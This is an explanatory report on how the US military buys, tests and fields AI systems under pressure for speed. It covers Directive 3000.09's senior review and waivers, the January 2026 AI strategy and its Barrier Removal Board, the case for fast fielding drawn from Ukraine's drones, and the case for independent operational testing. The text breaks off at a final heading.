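# Military AI procurement under time pressure: shortened safety reviews and who answers for fielded systems

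## How a military AI system is bought, reviewed and fielded

Military AI procurement is the process by which armed forces buy, test and field software that learns from data. Examples include chatbots that draft staff papers, programs that pick out vehicles in drone video, and weapons that choose their own targets once someone has switched them on. Armed forces built their buying rules around ships, aircraft and missiles, which take years to develop and then change slowly, whereas AI software can change every few weeks. The war in Ukraine and competition with China have given governments reasons to field AI sooner, and some now shorten or waive checks that used to come before fielding.

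The United States has the best-documented process. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) can put a new system through up to five checks: developmental testing, operational testing, security authorisation, legal weapons review and senior review. Each check ends with an official's signature, which the official can withhold before fielding. If the system later fails, the signatures show who judged it good enough and on what evidence.

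Statutes require some of the checks, so only Congress can remove them. Others are non-statutory requirements, which the Pentagon set for itself and can waive without asking Congress. A waiver is a written decision to skip or postpone a required review. The difference now matters in practice because the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats non-statutory requirements as rules to waive when they slow fielding.

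### The five checks

Engineers carry out developmental testing during design to learn whether the system meets its specification. For a program that recognises vehicles, they might show it thousands of labelled images it has never seen and count the mistakes. The programme manager, the official in charge of the purchase, signs the test plan and is responsible for the results, a duty that comes mainly from Pentagon instructions. By signing, the manager attests that the system performed as specified under conditions the engineers chose. This is useful to know, but it does not show that the system works in a war.

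In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions while somebody plays an enemy trying to defeat it. Each armed service has a test agency that runs the trial and signs the report. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) in 1983 to oversee this testing independently of the buyers. For the major programmes it oversees, the test office approves the test plan beforehand. Afterwards it reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. By law, a major weapons programme may not go beyond limited initial production until it has completed operational testing. The law does not require the system to pass, so officials can still buy it in quantity after a poor report.

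Before software runs on a government network, an authorising official must sign an authority to operate, which is a written acceptance of the security risk. This is one kind of risk acceptance, a formal decision to field a system despite a known hazard. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to protect their systems, and executive-branch policy requires the signature. The official considers whether an intruder could get in or data could leak out, so an AI model that mistakes ambulances for missile launchers could easily pass.

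A military or civilian lawyer for the service buying the weapon signs its legal review. The lawyer decides whether troops could lawfully use the weapon as intended, which depends partly on whether they can direct it at a military target and whether it causes needless suffering. The review does not approve any particular strike. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to make this determination for any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Britain and Ukraine are parties, but the United States and Israel are not. The American duty comes from the Pentagon's own directives.

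The fifth check, senior review, is added to the other four only for certain autonomous weapons. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve such a weapon before development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Only internal policy requires this review.

### The buying routes

The number of these signatures a system receives depends a good deal on how the Pentagon buys it. Programme managers have been able to choose among several routes since 2020, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a further reorganisation in November 2025 to speed up procurement. The table lists the main routes under the Pentagon's instructions and the underlying statutes.

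| Route | Purpose | Effect on the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Major programme | Large, costly systems such as aircraft and ships | All the checks that fit the system apply, and the statute holds back full production until operational testing is complete |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Prototypes and rapid fielding within about five years | Drops many major-programme rules, including the statutory production stop; a demonstration may replace the full operational test |
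| Software pathway | Software that changes continually, with a first usable version in about a year | Spreads testing across small releases; security officials can authorise a development process in place of each release |
| Urgent operational need | A gap that endangers troops or a current mission, with fielding in under two years | Replaces the full operational test with a quick assessment and delays much of the paperwork |
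| Prototype agreement | Trial projects, often with firms new to defence | Leaves the tests largely to the terms of the agreement; a successful prototype can go into production without a new competition |

A prototype agreement is a form of contract, so an official can combine it with the middle tier or the software pathway. The Pentagon has had separate procedures for software written with AI help since 8 September 2026, when guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took effect (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026).

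Congress was unusually explicit about trading testing for speed in urgent purchases. Under a rapid acquisition law that dates from 2002, a senior official can waive statutes and regulations on testing to get equipment to troops quickly. The equipment must still undergo an operational assessment under the test office's procedures, and whoever decides on deployment must be told about its deficiencies. But the law bars the process from making any deficiency the determining factor in that decision, so equipment can be deployed despite known problems.

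The faster acquisition routes reduce operational testing more than any other check. All of them still require legal review and security authorisation, at least on paper. For weapons with autonomous functions, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, also requires developmental and operational testing "regardless of acquisition pathway". Its definition of fielding expressly includes middle-tier purchases and prototypes that troops use in operations. The armed services must carry out "appropriate" tests, but the Pentagon's test office approves test plans only for major programmes and others that it oversees. Weapons bought on a fast route may therefore still have to be tested, but without an independent office to judge the testing.

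A route can also change the consequences for a person who refuses a request. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November on counter-drone weapons, whether or not they use AI. Reviewers can still refuse a request to employ such weapons, but Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", meaning the harm that delay might do. These officials must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Completed legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected memo drops an earlier line under which a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a "fielding review".

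### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current public text in January 2023, when she held the same office. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to advise the services but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

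The process depends on two definitions. An autonomous weapon system is one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after somebody has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Weapons with a human supervisor who can stop an attack but does not have to approve it also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

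The line is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, describes a hypothetical brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a human chose.

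Autonomous weapons need senior review and semi-autonomous ones do not, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. The directive also exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects;
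- systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

These exemptions depend on a weapon's intended use, which can change. The directive therefore forbids commanders in the field from using or modifying an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved.

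The first approval comes before formal development. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request more input from them. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a plan for realistic testing exists, and that a lawyer has completed a preliminary review.

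The second approval comes before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research chief among the reviewers. Tests must already have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and the full legal review must be complete. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, so it does not require the lowest possible risk.

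For anything smaller than a major programme, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, a standard engineering milestone. A company that designs a weapon with its own money may pass that point before the Pentagon is involved. The Pentagon then has to rely entirely on the approval before fielding.

A one-sentence clause in the directive lets any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that term, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a substitute check. The four officials who can request a waiver are the same four who conduct the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the clause as a loophole, though it waives only the senior review, and the weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality. Congress now requires notice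 of each waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not fix what level is appropriate. It does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people, some of them in uniform, believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made this point about the 2012 version. It cited a four-star general who thought that the policy then in force obliged him to keep a human in any decision to use lethal force. The confusion persisted in 2026, when a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", as the news outlet NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The phrase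 does not appear in the 2023 rules, which exist in large part to govern weapons that attack without such a human.

### Its use so far, and the rewrite ordered in June 2026

Very little is public about how the review has worked. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy, that no weapon had yet needed the review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about later cases, a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. DefenseScoop still found the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026 (*Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Congress has ordered yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so its defence committees may know much more than the public.

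The directive sets out a procedure for approving offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the existence of that procedure is no evidence of whether any have been approved. The text therefore does not support what Just Security considers its natural reading, that the US military does not currently authorise such weapons. Just Security also notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

The rules may soon change, or may have changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year after that. The stated purpose was to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and to ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to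 rapid deployment", without specifying which barriers are unnecessary, and also calls for rigorous testing.

A week later Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians (Gallego, 2026). He also questioned whether anyone had done enough analysis for so short a deadline.

The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, and as of early December 2026 there is no public confirmation that the Pentagon has issued it. The January 2023 text remains the latest public version, and any changes since then are not publicly known. The Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give reasons, so Congress should know if the text has changed.

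Congress might also prevent the Pentagon from rewriting the senior review requirement on its own. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, and over the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

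### Software that recommends targets

All of these procedures apply to weapon systems, and the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Much of the AI that now shapes decisions to strike does not look like a weapon. It runs on a server, combines drone video with other intelligence, and gives an officer a ranked list of targets. Soldiers call such programs decision-support systems.

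If the Pentagon treats a program of this kind as ordinary software, none of the directive's requirements apply to it, including those for testing against a thinking enemy, clear controls, operator training and legal review. The program must still meet general software rules, such as the requirement for an authority to operate.

A service could also reasonably treat a recommendation tool as part of the weapon it feeds. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include related equipment, and the directive's list of semi-autonomous functions includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising targets, which is very close to what a recommendation tool does. The tool would then be semi-autonomous: still exempt from senior review, but subject to the testing and legal duties. The classification therefore determines whether those duties apply, and the service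 that wants the tool makes it first. The working group that advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval does so when a service or agency asks.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the June memorandum, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, although the directive defines one by its function rather than its physical form. Software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones can "select and engage" targets as the definition describes. The paper proposes to count as an autonomous weapon any agent, embodied or not, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close the gap for software that commands weapons directly, but it would do less about software that only recommends targets, because a person still makes the selection, at least formally. Elsewhere the paper would also include any agent whose actions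 can lead to a kill, which might well cover recommendation tools.

Just Security also finds it unclear how the definitions would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. In his letter, Gallego listed "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Article 36 is worded more broadly than the American directive, so a state party could find it harder to argue that software that picks out targets is neither a weapon nor a "means or method of warfare". Whether the article covers a given tool is still a matter of interpretation.

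### One tool on two routes

Tally, a hypothetical program, analyzes drone video and intercepted radio signals and ranks buildings and vehicles for an Army targeting officer, who decides what the artillery will hit.

On the slow route, the Army treats Tally as part of the artillery system and buys it within a major programme. On the fast route, an innovation office finds that a company already sells something similar, signs a prototype agreement and classes Tally as software.

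| Question | Signature on the slow route | Signature on the fast route |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet its specification? | Programme manager, on government test results | Agreements officer, on tests the company agreed to run |
| Does it work for ordinary troops against an enemy? | Army test agency, then the test office in its report to Congress | A unit commander, after a short trial |
| Is the security risk acceptable? | Authorising official, for the whole system | Authorising official, with conditions, relying on an earlier approval of the cloud service |
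| Can troops use it lawfully? | Army lawyer | None, because nobody has called it a weapon |
| Does it need senior review? | Acquisition official, in a written finding that it is semi-autonomous | None |
| Should the Army field it? | The official who approves production | The head of the innovation office |

Neither column includes a senior review or a waiver, and the fast route breaks no rule. Most of the difference between the two columns follows from one early decision about how to classify Tally, and there may be no written record of that decision.

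Suppose a year later the Army connects Tally to a battery of attack drones, which fly at the top-ranked target unless the officer objects within 30 seconds. Even if Tally's code has hardly changed, the combined system can now select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Because it is built for attack, none of the defensive exemptions applies. The system needs both senior approvals, or a waiver from the Deputy Secretary.

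Suppose that Tally, in its original form, ranks a clinic as a command post, the officer accepts the recommendation, and shells kill the patients. Who caused the harm, who is accountable and who is liable are separate questions. The officer, the gun crew and the engineers who trained the program on too few pictures of clinics all helped cause it. Accountability means being required to explain a decision and bear consequences for it, and it can fall on people who were nowhere near the guns, such as the official who approved production. Liability means owing compensation under the law. The government might pay the families without disciplining anyone, or discipline the officer without paying the families.

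If the program took the slow route, an investigator could ask the Army test agency why the trial included no clinics. On the fast route, the closest person to ask is a unit commander who tried the program briefly but was not responsible for testing it.

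## The case that delay is the greater danger

If the Army had kept Tally in testing for another year, its mistake about the clinic would have killed nobody that year, but enemy guns it could have found might have kept firing at American soldiers. An investigator can trace the shelling of the clinic to the official who approved Tally, but nobody traces the deaths of soldiers whose equipment was still awaiting approval. People who want faster fielding think this imbalance distorts the whole review process. An official who approves a bad system may lose his career, while one who delays a good system for a year risks very little.

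### Why speed might save lives

The usual example of equipment that came too late is the mine-resistant truck. In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 of these vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and in the meantime bombs killed many troops in lighter vehicles. It is less certain how many of those troops the new trucks would have saved, since the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found in 2012 that cheaper vehicles with medium armour protected troops about as well. Testing had little to do with the delay, which came mostly from officials who did not act on the request. The Pentagon's inspector general later faulted the Marine Corps for how it handled the request.

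Enemies can make a weapon obsolete faster than a committee can review it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, had a 70% success rate when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after the Russians adapted their jamming, the rate had fallen to 6%. Years of American testing had not prevented the drop. A six-month review might well approve a weapon for conditions that no longer exist.

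Commercial AI models go out of date quickly too. If a company releases a better model every three months and the Pentagon takes six months to approve one, its staff are always two versions behind. This lag matters in combat as well as in office work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran.

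The case for speed is strongest for equipment that troops need now and whose failures do limited harm. Suppose a month of testing would cut the chance of a failure that kills 20 people from 10% to 5%. On average, the test saves one life. If the system would save two lives a month in the field, the delay would lose more lives than the test saves. But if the failure would kill 100 people, the same test saves five lives on average and is well worth the delay. In peacetime, keeping a system in testing usually causes no deaths, although it leaves troops less time to learn to use it.

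### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's drones are the best real example of fast fielding. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian government cut down the peacetime trials for new weapons so that drones could reach the front after short tests. In April 2023 it set up Brave1, a programme that gives developers grants and connects them with units willing to try their products. Many units also buy drones themselves and modify them in their own workshops, so they can respond to new Russian jamming without waiting for a ministry.

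Ukraine's defence ministry said that it bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using an onboard camera. Battlefield results also influence what Ukraine buys. Units upload video of their strikes, officials check it and award points, and the units spend the points on more drones from an online market, where they soon stop buying drones that don't work.

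Many of the drones do fail. Jakub Jajcay, who served with an attack drone team in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that 43% of his team's sorties hit their target. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of bad weather, jamming or technical problems. In 2024 Adam Bry, the head of the American manufacturer Skydio, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's drone had not been very successful at the front, where Russian jamming was heavy. Skydio used what it learned there to design its next model, which is how supporters of fast fielding think the process should work.

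Ukraine can tolerate failure rates like these because a failed drone costs a few hundred dollars and the pilot, usually some distance away, sees at once that it has missed. Mistakes can be harder to detect with software that recommends targets. Video of a strike may show that a shell hit the intended building, but not that the building was a clinic. The soldiers who use the program could repeat the same mistake for months without learning from it.

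Most of the Ukrainian evidence is also about aircraft that people steer. According to a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for CSIS, only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 used AI for guidance. She estimated that autonomous navigation could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is a strong argument for fielding such software quickly, but the estimate doesn't measure how often the software picks the wrong target.

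### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth made speed a general policy on 9 January 2026, when he signed the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). In it, he describes military AI as a race and asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He is in effect asking them to assume, in the arithmetic above, that every month of delay leads to deaths, whether or not it does.

In the strategy's best-known sentence, Hegseth asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system pursues the goals people intended, while officials often use it for agreement among offices. The first meaning seems more natural in a document about AI, and on that reading Hegseth accepts that some systems will behave in ways nobody wanted. He estimates neither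 risk, and he applies the same judgment to every use of AI, from office chatbots to what he calls "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

The strategy sets a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI office) was given the job of arranging this. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to a notice on Newsroom America.

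Practice has been much slower. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in January that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would go live "later this month" on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, according to Vincent in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ChatGPT had gone through "months of security testing", according to Tucker in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A supporter of the strategy could fairly cite this delay as proof that the old process is slow. But approving a new supplier is harder than updating a model from an approved one, so later updates may come closer to 30 days. The Pentagon also evidently thought the security testing was worth the wait, even under a policy that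 favours speed.

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with problems in data sharing, authorities to operate, contracting and hiring. In his January speech, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Lopez reported. The strategy still provides for checking how fielded systems perform. It calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators within days, and one of its lead projects is meant to improve simulation. The main change is that troops get the system earlier, and much of the evidence about whether it works comes from their use of it.

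### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly. The board can waive non-statutory requirements itself and escalate other obstacles to more senior officials. The table shows how the waiver power applies to the checks that a military AI system may have to pass.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Can the board waive it? |
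|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before full production of a major weapons programme | Statute | No |
| Operational assessment of urgently bought equipment | Statute | No |
| Developmental testing | Mainly Pentagon instructions | Mostly yes |
| Testing of autonomous weapons bought on fast routes | Mainly Directive 3000.09 | Probably |
| Authority to operate | Statute and executive-branch policy, with detailed Pentagon procedures | The Pentagon's own procedures, but not the duty to protect the network |
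| Legal weapons review | Pentagon directives | Probably, but the law of war still binds anyone who uses the weapon |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear, because the directive gives this power to the Deputy Secretary |

The "probably" entries matter most for systems bought on the faster routes. A major aircraft programme would keep its operational test whatever the board decided, but a small autonomous weapon might lose its test.

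Congress has placed some duties outside the board's authority. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks to govern its use of AI.

There appears to be no public record of what the board has waived. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions, give reasons or set an end date for a waiver. This makes the policy very hard to judge. The board may have spent the year removing duplicate forms, which few people would object to, or it may have excused targeting software from tests against enemy deception.

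### One leader and a monthly report

The strategy names seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader who must show progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Supporters can reasonably argue that this makes responsibility clearer than the traditional process does. When five officials each sign for one aspect of a system, all five can claim after a failure that their own part was sound, but a project leader who answers for the result cannot use that excuse.

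Hegseth applied the same idea higher up. He made the under secretary the Pentagon's only chief technology officer, with decision authority and accountability for outcomes, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The under secretary has overseen the AI office, which runs the projects, since 2025. He also receives the projects' monthly reports, is in charge of the board that can excuse them from checks, and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. This makes it easy to know whom to ask when something goes wrong, but the official who most wants the projects to move quickly also has a large say in which checks they can skip.

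The waiver power also complicates the project leader's accountability. If a system fails in a way that a waived test would have caught, the leader can point out that the board granted the waiver, and the board can reply that the leader asked for it. The September guidance on AI-assisted software adds more people who may have to answer for a failure. Developers remain "fully accountable" for code they write with AI, as Harper reported, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

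Three of the strategy's four measures concern pace or popularity: how fast a tool reaches its users, how long an operational cycle takes and how much people use the tool. The fourth, "mission impact", could cover almost anything, and Hegseth left the AI office to define it. Future funding decisions are to rest "principally" on usage and mission impact.

The results that officials have cited are mostly of the first kind. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by July, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, work that usually takes nine to 12 months. If the orders were as good as before, this is a large improvement. The official's figures do not cover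 how many errors the orders contained or how carefully the staff checked them.

None of the three speed and usage measures would record a wrong answer, a near miss or a civilian death. They may discourage a leader from looking for problems. If a team takes its program offline for a month to investigate a fault, its speed and usage will fall, and its competitors for funding will look better. The strategy promises "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning", but that works only if somebody counts the failures.

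The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

### The lead projects after their deadline

The strategy gave the seven projects six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration with the military users who would take them over. The Pentagon does not seem to have reported publicly whether all seven did so.

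GenAI.mil is furthest along, but it opened in December 2025, before Hegseth signed the strategy. In May it was the only project the AI office had rolled out, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

Agent Network followed on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline. It uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders (Edwards, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, 2026). Directive 3000.09 may not cover this kind of decision-support software.

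Swarm Forge, which tries out new ways of fighting with AI, has held at least one live trial. In January, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks, according to the Potomac Officers Club. The targets could not jam radio signals or return fire, so the trial was closer to a demonstration than to an operational test. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the AI office chose 25 companies, including Anduril and AeroVironment, for a second event scheduled for June.

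Much less is public about the other four projects. They cover simulation, turning technical intelligence into weapons, deterrence, and AI agents for office work. When Andrew Mapes, the acting deputy head of the AI office, described them to Federal News Network in May, he talked mostly about what they would do.

### From a strategy to presidential and buying orders

In June the policy gained presidential backing. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, also told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement processes so they can bring in new models quickly from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national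 security staff.

NSPM-11 is more favourable to testing than the January strategy. By the same October date, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Shared methods and a permanent range could speed up reviews without weakening them, because each programme would no longer have to invent its own test.

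The first version of Hegseth's counter-drone memo, dated 28 September and released on 2 October, takes a similar approach. It covers the defence of American bases and infrastructure against drones, where delay has an obvious cost. It deals with four causes of delay: authorities to operate, permission to use radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. The main rules appear in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026):

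- Lawyers should generally finish a legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should reuse earlier test data and approvals, and may grant temporary or conditional approval when testing supports a low or manageable risk.
- If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the person who made it notifies the Secretary's office.

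The AI office must also create a single process that cuts security approval from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already passed testing. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026).

These rules are easier to defend than a general power to waive, since most of them save time by removing repeated work. For AI, much depends on what counts as a "material change". A software update can alter how a system identifies drones while its hardware and stated use stay the same, and somebody must notice this before a new safety review can begin. Officials must also report denials to the task force, but the published summary mentions no such duty for approvals, so the memo puts more pressure on those who refuse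 than on those who approve. That may be a fair correction if reviewers have been too cautious, but it could also lead them to approve systems they have real doubts about.

### A command that would buy its own drones

Hegseth has also begun to reorganise the military around this approach. In June he created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

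American combatant commands normally fight with equipment that the Army, Navy and other services buy for them. The new command would have "service-like authorities", which probably means it could buy equipment and train people itself, as Special Operations Command already does. A commander who both buys and uses drones would hear about their faults quickly and would find it hard to blame anyone else for them. That commander would also have a strong interest in judging the purchases a success, and the test office exists to guard against this conflict of interest.

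The command needs authorisation from Congress, and Pentagon officials are due to discuss its buying powers with legislators by 31 December. According to the November memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation follows. He can delegate only powers he already has, so the statutory testing rules would still apply to whatever the command bought.

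## The case for independent testing before use

Before 1983 the Pentagon's head of testing answered to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was also responsible for developing the weapons. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983) quotes a senior congressional staffer who compared the Pentagon to students who write and grade their own exams.

Asman's paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation described tests against easy targets that did not fight back. When a weapon did badly, officials often lowered the standard it had to meet. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A programme manager has a schedule to keep and superiors who want the weapon, and the manufacturer loses money if it fails. If they give it the benefit of every doubt, many small, defensible judgments can lead to the approval of a weapon that doesn't work.

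Congress responded by creating the test office outside the buyers' chain of command. Pentagon leaders objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, but the Senate voted for it 91 to 5, partly because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam. Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent. The President can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

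The January 2026 AI strategy partly restores the older arrangement. The official in the same post now oversees both the lead AI projects and the board that can waive their tests, but not the test office itself.

### What a second opinion has found

The most detailed evidence on the office's value dates from 1997. *Test and Evaluation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the testing of 13 weapons. The test office consistently wanted more tests before full production than the armed services did. On five of the weapons, the office and the service drew different conclusions from the results.

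The Army made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin anti-tank missile after its operational test in 1993, and argued that technical tests were enough to show that the new version was fit for combat. The test office insisted on another operational test. It also made soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, and some of those missiles then failed to leave the launch tube. The Army traced the fault to a badly designed wiring harness and replaced it. A team that updates its software every few weeks is in much the same position, because the product has changed since troops last tested it and the engineers are confident that the changes did no harm.

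Independent tests can also give troops good reason to trust a new weapon. The office insisted that the Army put the old model of the Apache helicopter through the same exercises as the new Longbow version. The Longbow scored 300 kills and never hit its own side, while the old model scored 75 kills and hit its own side 34 times.

The office cannot stop a purchase. It judged the M1A2 tank unsafe because the turret moved without a command and a machine gun fired by accident, but the Pentagon approved full production anyway. The Army needed two more rounds of testing to confirm that it had fixed these faults. Service officials told GAO that much of the extra testing the office wanted was unnecessary or unaffordable. GAO was not entirely neutral, since it had opposed an attempt to weaken the office in 1994. But the commanders of the services' own test agencies also wanted to keep the office, even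 though it often overruled them.

Even the mine-resistant truck benefited from independent testing. The test office found deficiencies that led to improvements, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), which cites an article by the test office's former director, Michael Gilmore. The letter credits the improvements with saving more than 2,000 lives. That figure is probably too high, given the doubts about how many lives the trucks themselves saved.

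Supporters want the independent check to come before fielding partly because the independent testing office has less power afterwards. In 1997 the services were still disputing its authority over tests held after full production began. Once full production begins, the Pentagon has committed the money and troops may depend on the weapon. Testing before fielding also delays weapons that work, since they too have to wait for their tests, although Asman argued that an independent office would delay only weapons that do not work.

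### The May 2025 order

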